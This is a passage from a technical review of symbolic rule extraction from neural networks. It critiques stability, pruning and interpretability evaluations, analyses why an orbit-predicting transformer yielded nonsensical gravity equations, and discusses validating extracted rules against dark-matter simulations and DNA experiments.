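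*A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) extends this idea to whole rules. It groups candidates by structure, so two trees that use the same variables at the same nodes count as one even if their thresholds differ. It then tests whether the best structure is reliably better than the others. If the result is unclear, it runs the network on more inputs and tests again until the choice is stable or the method reaches a preset limit.

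How easily rules can be extracted can also depend on the network. *Teaching the Teacher* (2025) applied symbolic distillation to networks for 20 datasets and repeated the process with different random seeds. Some of the networks were trained with a penalty that made their outputs change more smoothly with their inputs. The equations distilled from these networks had R² scores on test data that were as good as those from ordinary networks or significantly better. Adding the penalty requires retraining, so it is of little use to someone who has only downloaded a finished model.

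Stability is also no guarantee of quality. A method that returns "always active" every time is perfectly stable.

### Why several rules can fit equally well

Repeated extraction sometimes gives different rules because more than one rule fits. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same death. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes Breiman's example of two statisticians who fit different models to the same data. Both models pass the standard checks but describe how nature works differently.

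The Rashomon set is the set of models in a given class, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, that perform about as well as the best one. Noise is one reason it can be large. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that researchers have proved, in specific cases, that noisy processes tend to allow many models of about equal accuracy. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty due to noise, which no amount of data can remove, from uncertainty due to too little or poor-quality data.

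Both causes should matter less for rule extraction than for ordinary science, because a network's outputs usually contain no noise and a researcher can collect as many as the computing budget allows. But three other causes remain:

- **Correlated inputs.** As in the earlier example with x1 and x2, rules based on either variable fit equally well until a query separates them.
- **Rules that are too simple.** If no short rule can describe the model, many short rules may describe it about equally badly. This probably explains the two conflicting rules for AlphaGenome's polymerase signal.
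- **Different ways to write the same rule.** For example, "not (A or B)" is the same as "not A and not B". These differences are harmless, but a crude comparison of formulas would count them as instability.

For some kinds of rule, including decision trees, researchers can now list or compactly represent the whole Rashomon set. They can then check what the good rules have in common instead of relying on the first one the search finds. If every good rule uses the number of rings, that is strong evidence that the model's output depends on rings or something closely tied to them. If only half do, researchers should not draw that conclusion from a single rule.

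### Size, depth and redundant rules

Most studies measure readability by size, such as the number of rules, conditions or nodes. These counts are easy to compute but only loosely related to how hard a rule is to understand. A decision tree of depth ten can have 1,024 leaves, too many to take in, but each prediction depends on at most ten conditions. A four-node equation can be unreadable if one of its variables is labeled only "feature 10236".

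Stan and colleagues relate readability to the psychologist George Miller's finding that people can hold about seven items in working memory, and suggest grouping related conditions into larger concepts. Miller's number is only a loose guide for rules, because someone reading a formula on paper doesn't have to memorise it. Stan and colleagues also cite evidence that naming conditions with terms from a field's ontology makes surrogates easier to understand.

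Condition counts from different papers are comparable only if the papers count conditions the same way. Counts can differ even within one paper. Alsowail and colleagues' final breast-cancer model has four rules, and one of their tables implies an average of three conditions per rule, while another gives an average of six. The larger figure may count each comparison as two logical statements, one that looks up a value and one that compares it with a threshold.

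The simplest way to make a rule set more readable is to remove rules that do nothing. Alsowail and colleagues started with a set of 14 rules for breast cancer that was right 89% of the time. They tested the set without each rule, each pair and each group of three, which took 469 experiments. Removing one particular rule lowered accuracy to 36%, but removing any one of eight others barely changed it. Removing one group of three raised accuracy to 92%.

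They also tried two other ways of choosing rules. One started from the importance of the features in each rule, and the other used Shapley values to measure each rule's contribution:

| Method | Rules kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 14 | 89% |
| Removing rules and retesting | 11 | 92% |
| Feature importance, then retesting | 5 | 90% |
| Shapley values | 4 | 92% |

For diabetes, Shapley values reduced 31 rules to eight, and accuracy rose from 72% to 73%.

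Pruning clearly helped, but the rise in accuracy for breast cancer is less certain. The published accuracies match a test set of 171 patients, which is 30% of the 569 in the dataset. If the test set was that size, the three rules labelled harmful reduced the number of correct answers by only one, two and three, and the best of 469 experiments could easily classify a few more patients correctly by luck. Choosing the rules on a separate set of patients would settle whether the improvement is real.

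The three methods also kept different rules. Only two of the original 14 rules appear in all three selections, and the feature-importance method kept a rule that had been labelled harmful in the removal experiments. This is another example of the Rashomon effect, although here all the candidates came from a single tree.

Pruning for accuracy can reduce fidelity. If a rule reproduces one of the network's mistakes, deleting it makes the rule set more accurate but less faithful. The pruning criterion should be agreement with the network if the goal is to explain the network, or agreement with the diagnoses if the goal is a good diagnostic rule.

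### What studies with people show

Counting a rule's conditions does not show whether people use the rule well. Stan and colleagues describe experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues with 3,800 participants, in which people who could see how a model worked were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes. Information overload seems to have been one reason. Stan and colleagues also cite a review of twenty cognitive biases that can affect how people interpret rules, such as fixing on one value or looking for confirmation of what they already believe. A scientist who finds a rule easy to read may therefore trust it too readily.

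Experts' opinions are another source of evidence. In *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis*, Musiał, Zieliński and Danel (2025) present SEAL, a graph network that divides a molecule into fragments and adds up their contributions. They showed chemists 19 compounds, each with nine versions of the same drawing. Each version highlighted about half the atoms, and the chemists chose the one that best showed which atoms make the compound more soluble in water. The highlighting came from SEAL, standard explanation methods and two random controls, one of which highlighted random fragments. The chemists did not know which method had produced each version.

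SEAL's drawing received the most votes for 14 of the 19 compounds. If all nine options were equally likely to win, we would expect it to win about two. Some of the other methods produced identical drawings, so the methods' wins add up to more than 19.

This is good evidence that chemists find SEAL's highlights sensible, but not that the highlights are faithful, because the chemists were asked about solubility rather than what the network computes. If a network relied on the wrong atoms, chemists would vote against a perfectly faithful drawing. They also judged highlighted atoms rather than rules, and choosing a drawing is easier than using one. In a more direct test of a rule, chemists would predict the model's output for new molecules, with and without the rule, and try to spot the cases where the model is wrong.

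Musiał and colleagues also report "fidelity" scores, but they use the word for how often the predicted class changes when they hide the atoms that an explanation marks as important. On a dataset about drugs that block a heart channel, hiding up to 10% of the atoms changed the prediction in 63% of cases for SEAL and 47% for the next best method. They caution that this test relies on unrealistic molecules, which is partly why they asked chemists.

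### How researchers evaluate explanations in practice

Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies and found that researchers evaluate symbolic explanations in many ways and seldom test them on people. They recommend measuring at least an extracted rule's fidelity, complexity, and stability under small changes to the inputs, and checking later whether the rule still matches the model. Their review covers leading AI journals and conferences, so it may not reflect how chemists and biologists evaluate rules in their own journals.

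Evidence from genomics is more detailed and less encouraging. *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) surveyed 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025. Of these, 86% used only one explanation method, and nearly half relied on visual inspection to judge the result. Only 2.81%, or about 100 papers, tested an explanation in the laboratory. Most papers reported one to three successful examples, typically without disclosing how many others the researchers had examined.

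A language model extracted this information from the papers. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 100 and agreed with the model's output 98% of the time. However, the broad search terms included "attention mechanism", so the survey may include papers that used attention mainly to improve predictions rather than to explain them.

Zhou and colleagues applied five explanation methods to three DNA models that predict where transcription factors bind. The methods often disagreed about which letters mattered. Even the most similar pair of methods had an average rank correlation of 0.37. For the 20 most important positions, the highest average Jaccard similarity was 0.494. Two lists of 20 with that similarity share about 13 positions, so Zhou and colleagues overstate the disagreement when they describe this result as agreement on fewer than half of the positions.

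The comparison with known binding sites is more worrying. On one of the models, the methods usually found much of the site for CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive binding pattern. For SP1 and TBP, which bind DNA rich in particular letters, the highlighted region seldom overlapped the real site. Even so, it was easy to find individual sequences where a method looked excellent, and readers of a paper that showed only those sequences would not see the failures.

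These results concern importance maps, and nobody has surveyed extracted rules on this scale. But a researcher can select a rule in the same way, by running several searches and publishing the equation that looks most like known science. To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues recommend setting numerical criteria before looking at the explanations, comparing the explanations with random ones, and reporting results for all test cases.

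### What to report with a rule

A published rule should come with:

- the exact model and output it describes, and whether it is meant to hold for all inputs or only near one
- a definition of every symbol that a reader could check against an input, and a fidelity score for the rule in that form, as in the data-grounded fidelity of LogicXGNN
- the full table of agreements and disagreements for classes, or both R² and the typical error for numbers
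- the score of a trivial rule, such as "always active", on the same inputs
- the accuracy of both the model and the rule
- separate fidelity scores for held-out, perturbed and out-of-range inputs, and for any small groups that matter
- the result of a substitution or intervention, if the researchers claim that the model works the way the rule does
- the curve of fidelity against complexity, with an explanation of how they counted size
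- the number of repeated extractions, how often each variable came back, and any different rules that fitted about as well
- the failures as well as the successes, and an account of how they chose the examples
- a test with people from the field, if they claim that the rule is easy to understand or use

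## Diagnosing a meaningless rule with the planetary-orbit experiments

A search sometimes returns an equation that makes no scientific sense. The search itself may have failed, or the equation may be a fair description of a model that never learned the expected law. Planetary orbits are a good test case, because we already know what should come out. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between a star and a planet as

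F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict planetary orbits and then tried to extract this law from it. The transformer predicted positions almost perfectly, but the extracted equations were nonsense.

### A transformer that predicts orbits

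The training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. For each system, the transformer received a sequence of 1,000 positions, one body after another, at intervals of either a week or six months, but no masses or velocities. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins covering −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), and the transformer predicted the next bin. It had 109 million parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens.

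The transformer predicted orbits in new solar systems well. Its R² was above 0.9999, though this is less impressive than it sounds because planets move little between observations. Judging by the published errors, repeating the last position would give an R² of about 0.998 within each orbit. But the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this baseline's when predicting one step ahead, and still about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

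### The equations that came out

The transformer predicted only positions, so Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict forces. They first gave it 1% of the true force vectors (strength and direction) along the orbits of the solar system's eight planets. It predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned the transformer to predict only the strength of the force, using 9,000 simulated star-planet pairs. They added two labelled moments from each of 1,000 test systems, so that the transformer had some information about every test system. They then ran PySR separately on five samples of 1,000 predictions each, which they called galaxies, with m₁, m₂ and r as the variables.

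As a control, they applied the same procedure to an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state of each system, including the masses. For each test point, the oracle finds the two labelled points with the most similar states and bases its prediction on their forces. The table shows two of the transformer's five equations, leaving out constant multipliers:

| Source of the forces | Equation |
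|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Transformer, sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Transformer, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Oracle, all five samples | m₁m₂ / r² |

In the equation for sample 1, apart from a wave-like factor, the force grows with distance and shrinks as m₂ increases, the reverse of gravity. The equation for sample 2 doesn't include distance.

### Do the equations describe the transformer?

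Vafa and colleagues don't report how closely the five equations fit the transformer's predictions. This is a serious gap, because if an equation fits poorly, it describes neither the transformer nor nature.

The value of cos(cos(2.19m₁)) is always between 0.54 and 1, so it varies by less than a factor of two. True forces in the simulated systems can differ by a factor of more than a billion. Either this equation fits the transformer's predictions badly, or the transformer predicts nearly the same force for every system, in which case the fine-tuning achieved very little.

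Vafa and colleagues conclude from the five equations that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weak because, according to their appendix, each "galaxy" is a random selection of points from the same test set, and all the predictions come from one fine-tuned model. The samples therefore don't differ systematically. More likely, no short equation fits well, as with the two conflicting rules for AlphaGenome, and a different poor one happens to fit each sample best. Scoring each equation on the other four samples would test this. If the transformer did follow a different law in each sample, each equation should fit its own sample much better than it fits the other four.

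### Four possible causes

There are at least four reasons why the search might not have returned Newton's law:

- PySR failed to find or select a good equation for the transformer's outputs.
- The outputs depend on something other than the two masses and the distance.
- The original transformer had the information it needed to predict forces, but the fine-tuning did not bring it out.
- The transformer never learned anything like Newton's law.

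The remedy depends on the cause, since a better search won't help if the variables are wrong, and changing the variables won't help if the fine-tuning failed.

### Checking the search

With the same test points and PySR settings, the search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions all five times. The permitted operators were therefore sufficient, as was the limit of 20 nodes, because the law needs only about ten. If the search had also returned nonsense for the oracle, we could not have concluded anything about the transformer from this experiment.

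But the oracle is an easy test for the search. It copies forces from very similar states, so its outputs are close to the true forces. A search that succeeds on accurate data may fail on data with large errors. A stricter control would add errors as large as the transformer's to the oracle's outputs and run the search again.

Scoring Newton's law directly on the transformer's outputs would also help. If the law fitted better than cos(cos(2.19m₁)), the error would be in the search. Vafa and colleagues publish only the equation with the best PySR score from three runs on each sample. In the earlier example of a language model doing multiplication, the correct formula was on the Pareto front but PySR selected another, and the same could have happened here.

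### Checking the variables

The oracle's success also confirms that the two masses and the distance determine the true force, but they may not determine the transformer's output, because the transformer never received the masses.

The transformer also could not have inferred a typical planet's mass from its orbit, because a planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier star. Even Jupiter shifts the Sun by only about 0.005 AU, a third of the width of one bin. Two planets whose masses differ by a factor of 1,000 can therefore have practically identical orbits, even though the forces on them differ by the same factor. The two labelled moments from each test system contain the missing information, but the transformer would have to memorise a separate constant for each system to use it.

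Another result suggests that the missing masses are not the whole explanation. In the solar-system experiment, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1. This cancels both masses, but the predictions were still poor.

They also trained a second transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with more similar masses, between 0.0001 and 0.01 times that of the Sun. In such a pair, both bodies visibly circle their common centre of mass. The ratio of their distances from the centre gives the ratio of their masses, and the size and period of the orbit give the total. The positions therefore contain enough information to calculate both masses, but the search returned

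F ∝ m₁ / eʳ

This rule is a little closer to gravity, because the force increases with one of the masses and decreases with distance. But it decreases much too fast. Between 10 and 20 AU, it falls by a factor of about 22,000, while Newton's force falls by a factor of 4.

The output might also depend on another variable, such as the planet's position on the grid. Boosted trees would make a useful comparison, as in the AlphaGenome study. If they also fit the transformer's outputs poorly using only m₁, m₂ and r, the search probably needs other variables.

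### Checking the fine-tuning

The oracle cannot test the fine-tuning, because it only looks up labelled examples, while the transformer learns by gradually adjusting its weights, which can go wrong in other ways. For example, Vafa and colleagues did not rescale the forces in the larger experiment and trained the transformer to minimise squared error. A few systems with very large forces could therefore have dominated the training, while the oracle would have been largely unaffected. A better control would be a neural network that receives the true masses and positions and trains on the same labels in the same way. If it also led to a meaningless rule, the training procedure would be the likely cause.

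Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) show in *Where Structure Enters a World Model* that the results of fine-tuning depend on how the transformer was trained beforehand. They trained transformers of about the same size, also with 7,000 bins, on 100,000 simulated orbits. They then fine-tuned each one on 25 force vectors per orbit and measured whether its predicted forces pointed in the right direction. A force in exactly the right direction scores 1, and a force at right angles to the true one scores 0.

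The direction of the force should be the easiest part of Newton's law to learn, because the force on a planet always points towards the star, whatever the masses, and the input includes both positions. But the standard transformer averaged only 0.34. Another version scored 0.54 after the same fine-tuning. It had been trained to predict each planet's movement relative to its star, with an extra objective for how its internal state should change over time.

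The 0.54 comes from a single training run, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The test was also harder than it looks, because its stars were about 100 times as heavy as any in the training data.

Christou and colleagues also trained a version with the true forces as an extra target from the start. It scored only 0.28 after fine-tuning, so this design did poorly even when trained directly on forces. The problem therefore isn't only that predicting positions gives a transformer no reason to learn about forces.

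In a separate test, they used a linear formula to try to calculate each planet's acceleration from the internal states of several trained transformers, without fine-tuning them. The squared errors were about 99% as large as those from always predicting zero, although these transformers forecast orbits well. This suggests that the internal states did not contain the accelerations, or at least not in a form that a linear formula can use.

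Vafa and colleagues also tested three chat models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) without any fine-tuning. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the other positions were poor. Within one system the force is a constant divided by r², so someone who recognised the pattern would need only one labelled value. These models are now well behind the best ones, and the result may not hold for their successors.

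### The inductive bias probe

To test whether the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics at all, Vafa and colleagues developed what they call an inductive bias probe. They reasoned that a model that represents orbits in terms of masses, positions and velocities should easily learn other quantities that depend on them. The probe has five steps:

1. Describe the state of each system with six numbers for the masses, relative position and relative velocity.
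2. Make up 100 new quantities, each a randomly weighted sum of the six numbers.
3. For each quantity, fine-tune a fresh copy of the transformer on 100 labelled examples.
4. Use all 100 copies to make predictions for the same new inputs.
5. Measure how similar the predictions are for each pair of inputs, and compare the results with those of an oracle that learns the same quantities from the true state.

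For inputs A and B, the measure is the average of (prediction for A − prediction for B)² over all the copies. In this made-up example with three quantities, A and B have nearly the same state, while C has a very different one:

| Quantity | Oracle: A | Oracle: B | Oracle: C | Transformer: A | Transformer: B | Transformer: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
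| 2 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

The oracle's average squared difference is 0.01 for A and B and 4 for A and C. The transformer's is 1 for A and B but only 0.01 for A and C. It consistently treats A and C as alike, so it is generalising from something other than the physical state.

The real transformer showed the same kind of mismatch. Its predictions were often nearly the same for two orbits with very different states, and far apart for two orbits with nearly identical states. The second transformer, trained on pairs with similar masses, also did poorly, even in an easier test whose fine-tuning data included two points from every test orbit.

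The probe doesn't use PySR or the formula for gravity, so it is separate evidence that the search alone didn't cause the meaningless rule. But it relies on fine-tuning with only 100 examples, and it can't distinguish a transformer that never learned the state from one that learned it but doesn't use it for new tasks.

Results from the board game Othello show that a low score needs careful interpretation. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on lists of moves and used the probe to test whether they had learned to represent the board. One score measures whether a transformer makes the same prediction when different moves lead to the same board, and the other whether it makes different predictions for different boards. For both, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. In a separate test, they trained the transformers to tell which player had more pieces:

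| Transformer | Same board, same prediction | Different boards, different predictions | Accuracy on which player has more pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained on Othello games | 0.708 | 0.843 | 75.4% |
| Trained on Othello games | 0.703 | 0.624 | 95.6% |

Training on Othello games lowered one probe score considerably and did not improve the other. Yet the trained transformer was much better at a task that depends entirely on the board. Vafa and colleagues report that, across different kinds of network, better probe scores tended to go with better performance on such tasks. The comparison in the table shows that this pattern has exceptions, and that a model can contain useful information about the state despite a low score.

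They also fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the Othello board. Its boards often contained mistakes but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. Predicting the next move evidently doesn't require knowing the whole board. Similarly, predicting a planet's next position may not require knowing the force.

### Continuing an ellipse without a force

Johannes Kepler found a way to predict orbits in the early 17th century, decades before Newton published the law of gravitation. Two of Kepler's laws are enough to predict the rest of an orbit from part of it. Each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

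If the Sun is at the origin, every such ellipse has the equation

r = p − A·x − B·y

Here x and y are the planet's coordinates, r is its distance from the Sun, and p, A and B are constants for that orbit. Since there are three unknown constants, three past positions are enough to find them. Suppose a planet has been at (1, 0), (0, 1.5) and (−3, 0), at distances of 1, 1.5 and 3. Then

1 = p − A

1.5 = p − 1.5B

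3 = p + 3A

The solution is p = 1.5, A = 0.5 and B = 0, which gives the whole ellipse. To find the planet's next position, we move along the ellipse until the line from the Sun has swept out the same area as in earlier time intervals of the same length. The calculation doesn't use mass, force or the constant G.

A model that worked this way would still produce orbits that agree with Newton's law. A researcher could calculate accelerations from its predicted positions and perhaps recover the inverse-square law without fine-tuning, even though the model never calculated a force.

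The bins in Vafa and colleagues' data also make it difficult to calculate force locally. A straight line through the Earth's last two weekly positions misses the next one by about 0.014 AU, or about the width of one bin, because it leaves out the Sun's gravity. For Jupiter, the miss is 27 times smaller. Rounding can therefore hide most of the effect of gravity over a few weekly observations, whereas fitting a curve to a long history averages out the rounding errors. For much of this data, using the geometry of the orbit is probably a better way to predict the next position than calculating the force.

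### Changing what the transformer learns

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the transformer had not learned about forces and how to change that. They first examined the bins, each of which the transformer represents by a list of 768 numbers. These numbers are random at the start of training, so neighbouring bins are no more alike than distant ones, and the transformer has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

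Liu and colleagues took the trained transformer that Vafa and colleagues released and looked for a linear formula that converts each bin's numbers into its coordinate. The best formula had an R² of 0.86. Because the coordinates are spread evenly from −50 to 50 AU, this means a typical error of about 11 AU, twice Jupiter's distance from the Sun, which is far too large to calculate r usefully.

The poor map is a plausible obstacle to learning about forces, but it doesn't prove that the transformer couldn't have learned about them. The transformer predicts positions very accurately, so it must have usable information about where the bins are, perhaps in a nonlinear form. Liu and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the poor map a "deal breaker" for learning the law of gravity.

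In smaller experiments with simple waves, the map improved with more data and got worse with more bins. According to a fitted formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Using continuous coordinates as inputs avoids the problem, but Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found bins worked better. Liu and colleagues identified a likely reason. When a transformer forecasts many steps ahead, it uses its own predictions as inputs, and small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They therefore added random noise to the past positions during training but left the correct answers unchanged, so the transformer learned to make good predictions from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate forecasts than bins at every dataset size they tested.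 Without noise, bins could do better on large datasets.

These changes alone did not lead the transformer to represent forces accurately. For that, Liu and colleagues also had to limit its context, the number of past positions it can use. They then checked how well a linear formula could calculate two kinds of quantity from its internal states. The figures are approximate:

| Context | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
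|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| 2 positions | 0.9 | 0.999 |

The internal states contained an accurate description of the ellipse when the context was long, and an accurate value for the force when the context had only two positions.

Two positions are enough because of the way Newton's laws work over short times. Without any force, a planet would keep moving in a straight line at constant speed, so its next position would be twice the current one minus the previous one. Gravity adds a correction:

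next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

Liu and colleagues used a time step of 0.2 and units in which G times the sun's mass is 1. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 was at (0.980, −0.199) one step ago and is now at (1, 0). If it kept moving in a straight line at the same speed, it would next be at (1.020, 0.199). Its acceleration is (−1, 0), and multiplying that by 0.2² gives a correction of (−0.04, 0). Adding the correction gives (0.980, 0.199), which matches the true position to three decimal places. A transformer that receives only two positions needs something close to this correction to predict accurately.

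The transformers with longer contexts made better forecasts, however, so the version that represented force most accurately was not the best predictor. Choosing between them by prediction error alone would have favored the one that represents ellipses.

Liu argues in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that many different internal models can work equally well when a transformer has only one task. More varied tasks might separate them, because continuing an ellipse works for a single planet around a star but fails for chaotic motion, while Newton's laws apply to both. Building in more physics can also help. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Lemos and colleagues built Newton's laws of motion into a graph network, trained it on orbits, and recovered the law of gravitation from it.

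### What remains untested

Liu and colleagues used linear formulas to look for quantities they already knew about, such as force and the axes of an ellipse, but did not extract an equation. They acknowledge that this method requires knowing in advance what to look for, and that discovering an unknown law would need a further step such as symbolic regression.

Their task was also much simpler than the original one. Each simulation had one planet and a sun fixed at the origin, and all the simulations used the same time step. The sun's mass never varied, so the force per unit of mass depended only on the planet's current position. A network that computes many functions of position might contain a good approximation to the force by chance. Liu and colleagues don't report the score of an untrained network, which would show how much of the 0.999 score came from training.

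Two positions would not be enough in the original experiment, where the stars' masses varied by a factor of ten. The two positions show where the planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly the star pulls on it. A transformer would need at least a third position to estimate that.

It is also unclear whether the original transformer made its predictions by continuing ellipses. Liu and colleagues found accurate ellipse measurements in new transformers that used continuous coordinates, not in the one that produced the nonsensical equations. They also did not alter the force or ellipse information inside their transformers to see whether the predictions changed, so we don't know whether the transformers use that information.

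Running PySR on the transformer with two past positions would be a useful next experiment. Subtracting the straight-line continuation from each predicted position leaves the effect of gravity. For the horizontal coordinate, this should be close to −0.04·x/r³. PySR could find an expression this short if the transformer's predictions are accurate enough.

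## Testing whether an extracted rule holds in nature

We know that the equations extracted from the orbit transformer are wrong because we can compare them with Newton's law. A researcher who extracts a new rule has no known law to compare it with. High fidelity shows only that the rule describes the model, so the rule needs evidence from outside the model before it counts as a finding about nature.

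### What counts as evidence

The most basic requirement is to test the rule on independent data. The earlier rule "poisonous if the record lists chloride" would probably fail on records from a laboratory that stores its compounds differently.

A rule should also predict correctly outside the range of the data used to find it. Liang, Tao and Liu (2026), in *Bias Inheritance in Neural-Symbolic Discovery of Constitutive Closures Under Function-Class Mismatch*, simulated a substance that spreads and reacts, and tried to recover the formulas for both processes. When the training data covered only a narrow range of concentrations, prediction errors were smaller, even on new simulations, but the recovered formulas were much worse. The true reaction rate, u(1 − u), where u is the concentration, helps explain this. Between u = 0.45 and u = 0.55, the rate stays within 1% of 0.25, so a constant of 0.25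 fits almost perfectly there, but it is wrong at u = 1, where the true rate is zero.

A positive control, such as the oracle that Vafa and colleagues used, tests the extraction method rather than the rule. Passing this test doesn't validate a new rule that the method finds elsewhere, but failing it would be a good reason to distrust that rule.

None of these tests establishes a cause, because that requires changing the supposed cause in the real system while keeping everything else the same. For the chloride rule, this would mean replacing the chloride with another harmless ion and checking whether the compound still poisons fish. Changing the chloride entry in the model's input would show only what the model does.

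### A formula for the density around dark matter halos

The formula that Cranmer and colleagues extracted for dark matter has passed some of these tests. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and the formula predicts the excess density δ around a halo. A δ of 0 means average density, and a δ of 1 means twice the average. The formula has two steps:

e = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rⱼ)^C₇), summed over neighbouring halos

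δ = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M)

Here M is the halo's own mass, Mⱼ is a neighbour's mass, rⱼ is the distance to that neighbour, and the C's are fitted constants. The first step sums the neighbours' masses, giving less weight to distant ones. The second adjusts the total for the halo's own mass. The steps correspond to the messages between halos and the function that uses the sum of those messages, the two parts of the graph network that Cranmer and colleagues fitted separately.

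They compared four formulas on 215,854 halos from one simulated universe:

| Formula | Average error in δ |
|---|---|
| A constant | 0.421 |
| Designed by hand, using mass | 0.121 |
| Extracted, using speeds instead of masses | 0.120 |
| Extracted, using mass | 0.0882 |

The hand-designed formula is a weak baseline because it counts every neighbour within 20 distance units equally and ignores the rest. The extracted formula has adjustable constants that control how quickly a neighbour's influence fades with distance. Adding a similar fading influence to the hand-designed formula might remove much of the extracted formula's advantage. The target is also a smoothed density, so part of the extracted formula may describe the smoothing rather than the behaviour of dark matter.

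The test outside the training range is more impressive. Cranmer and colleagues withheld the halos with δ above 1, trained a new network on the rest, and extracted a formula with the same form as before. On the training halos, the network had an error of 0.0634 and the formula 0.0811. On the withheld halos, as the first section described, the formula was more accurate than the network, and its error was only slightly higher than on the training halos. As positive controls, the method also recovered several known force laws from simulated particles.

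All the halos came from a single simulation with one set of cosmological settings. Testing the formula on simulations with other settings would show whether its form is general. Observations would be a harder test because dark matter is invisible and its mass has to be inferred. The version that uses speeds may be more practical, since Cranmer and colleagues consider velocities the most direct observational information about halos. They interpret the relative speed of two halos as a stand-in for mass, because heavier halos pull matter in faster.

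Later work has built on the method more than it has tested the formula. *A universal equation to predict Ωm from halo and galaxy catalogues* (2023) used symbolic regression on a graph network to estimate how much matter the universe contains. Its equations also depended on the relative speeds of nearby halos. In 2026, Tan and colleagues, including Cranmer, still described the halo formula as a discovery that outperformed hand-designed models, but they did not retest it in their own experiments.

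Tests on real data are scarce in this field. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (Jespersen, 2026) found that, excluding work on instruments, only one in six articles applied graph networks to real data rather than just simulations.

### Rules fitted directly to laboratory data

Biologists can often test a rule by editing DNA. Separately from the AlphaGenome study, Saveliev and colleagues applied SeqMaestro directly to laboratory measurements instead of a neural model's predictions. Both approaches can provide evidence that a rule holds in nature.

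#### A known rule as a positive control

Polycomb proteins keep genes switched off, partly by adding a chemical mark to the proteins that DNA wraps around. In mouse stem cells, biologists used a drug to block the enzyme that adds the mark, then removed the drug and recorded where the mark returned first. SeqMaestro had to distinguish 1,860 stretches of DNA where the mark returned quickly from 3,929 where it returned slowly, using 200 DNA letters from each.

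The best ten-feature models had an AUROC of 0.87 on held-out DNA. One feature, the density of CG pairs, reached 0.84 by itself. This matches known biology, because one of the proteins that recruit the Polycomb system binds to CG pairs. Earlier experiments had also shown that inserting DNA rich in Gs and Cs is enough to start the mark. The cause had therefore already been tested by intervention, and SeqMaestro's task was to find it from sequences alone.

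To keep the language model from simply recalling this biology, Saveliev and colleagues ran SeqMaestro again without telling it about Polycomb, the mark or the enzyme, and CG density appeared again in the result. The second run also had a different target, the time each region took to recover, so it wasn't an exact repeat. A sparse sum that could use only letter positions and short strings provides better evidence, because it also selected CG density and no language model had proposed its features.

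#### Removing the named cause

As RNA polymerase II copies a gene into RNA, it pauses at particular places. Saveliev and colleagues compared 249,836 pause sites in human cells with the same number of other sites from the same genes. Every model that used ten features to tell the two apart had an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.96. The main features were a G at the pause site, a C or T just after it, and the number of Gs in the ten letters before it.

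To test whether Gs matter, researchers used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert 377 letters with no Gs near the start of the NDRG1 gene. Pausing almost disappeared throughout the inserted stretch. When they turned the same stretch around, pausing returned.

Reversing the stretch is a good control because its length and location stay the same. C on one DNA strand always faces G on the other, so the reversal puts Gs into the RNA where there had been none and removes every C. Removing the Cs also helps test whether pausing requires the RNA to fold. SeqMaestro had identified Gs and Cs further upstream as predictors of pausing, and Saveliev and colleagues suggest that the new RNA may fold there and slow the enzyme. Without Cs, RNA from the reversed stretch cannot fold by pairing G with C within the stretch, yet the enzyme still paused. Such folding is apparently not necessary for pausing, although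 it might contribute elsewhere.

The experiment is strong evidence that Gs are needed, at least in this gene. Because it removed all the Gs at once, it does not test the individual positions in the rule. Changing one G at a time, at and just before a known pause site, would test them.

#### A second measurement is not always a test of the rule

Another case concerns eIF4E, a protein that helps cells start making proteins from messenger RNA. When biologists inhibit it, some RNAs are translated much less and others are hardly affected. SeqMaestro separated 1,195 RNAs of each kind. Cells read RNA in groups of three letters, and the share of groups whose third letter is G or C distinguished the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.82.

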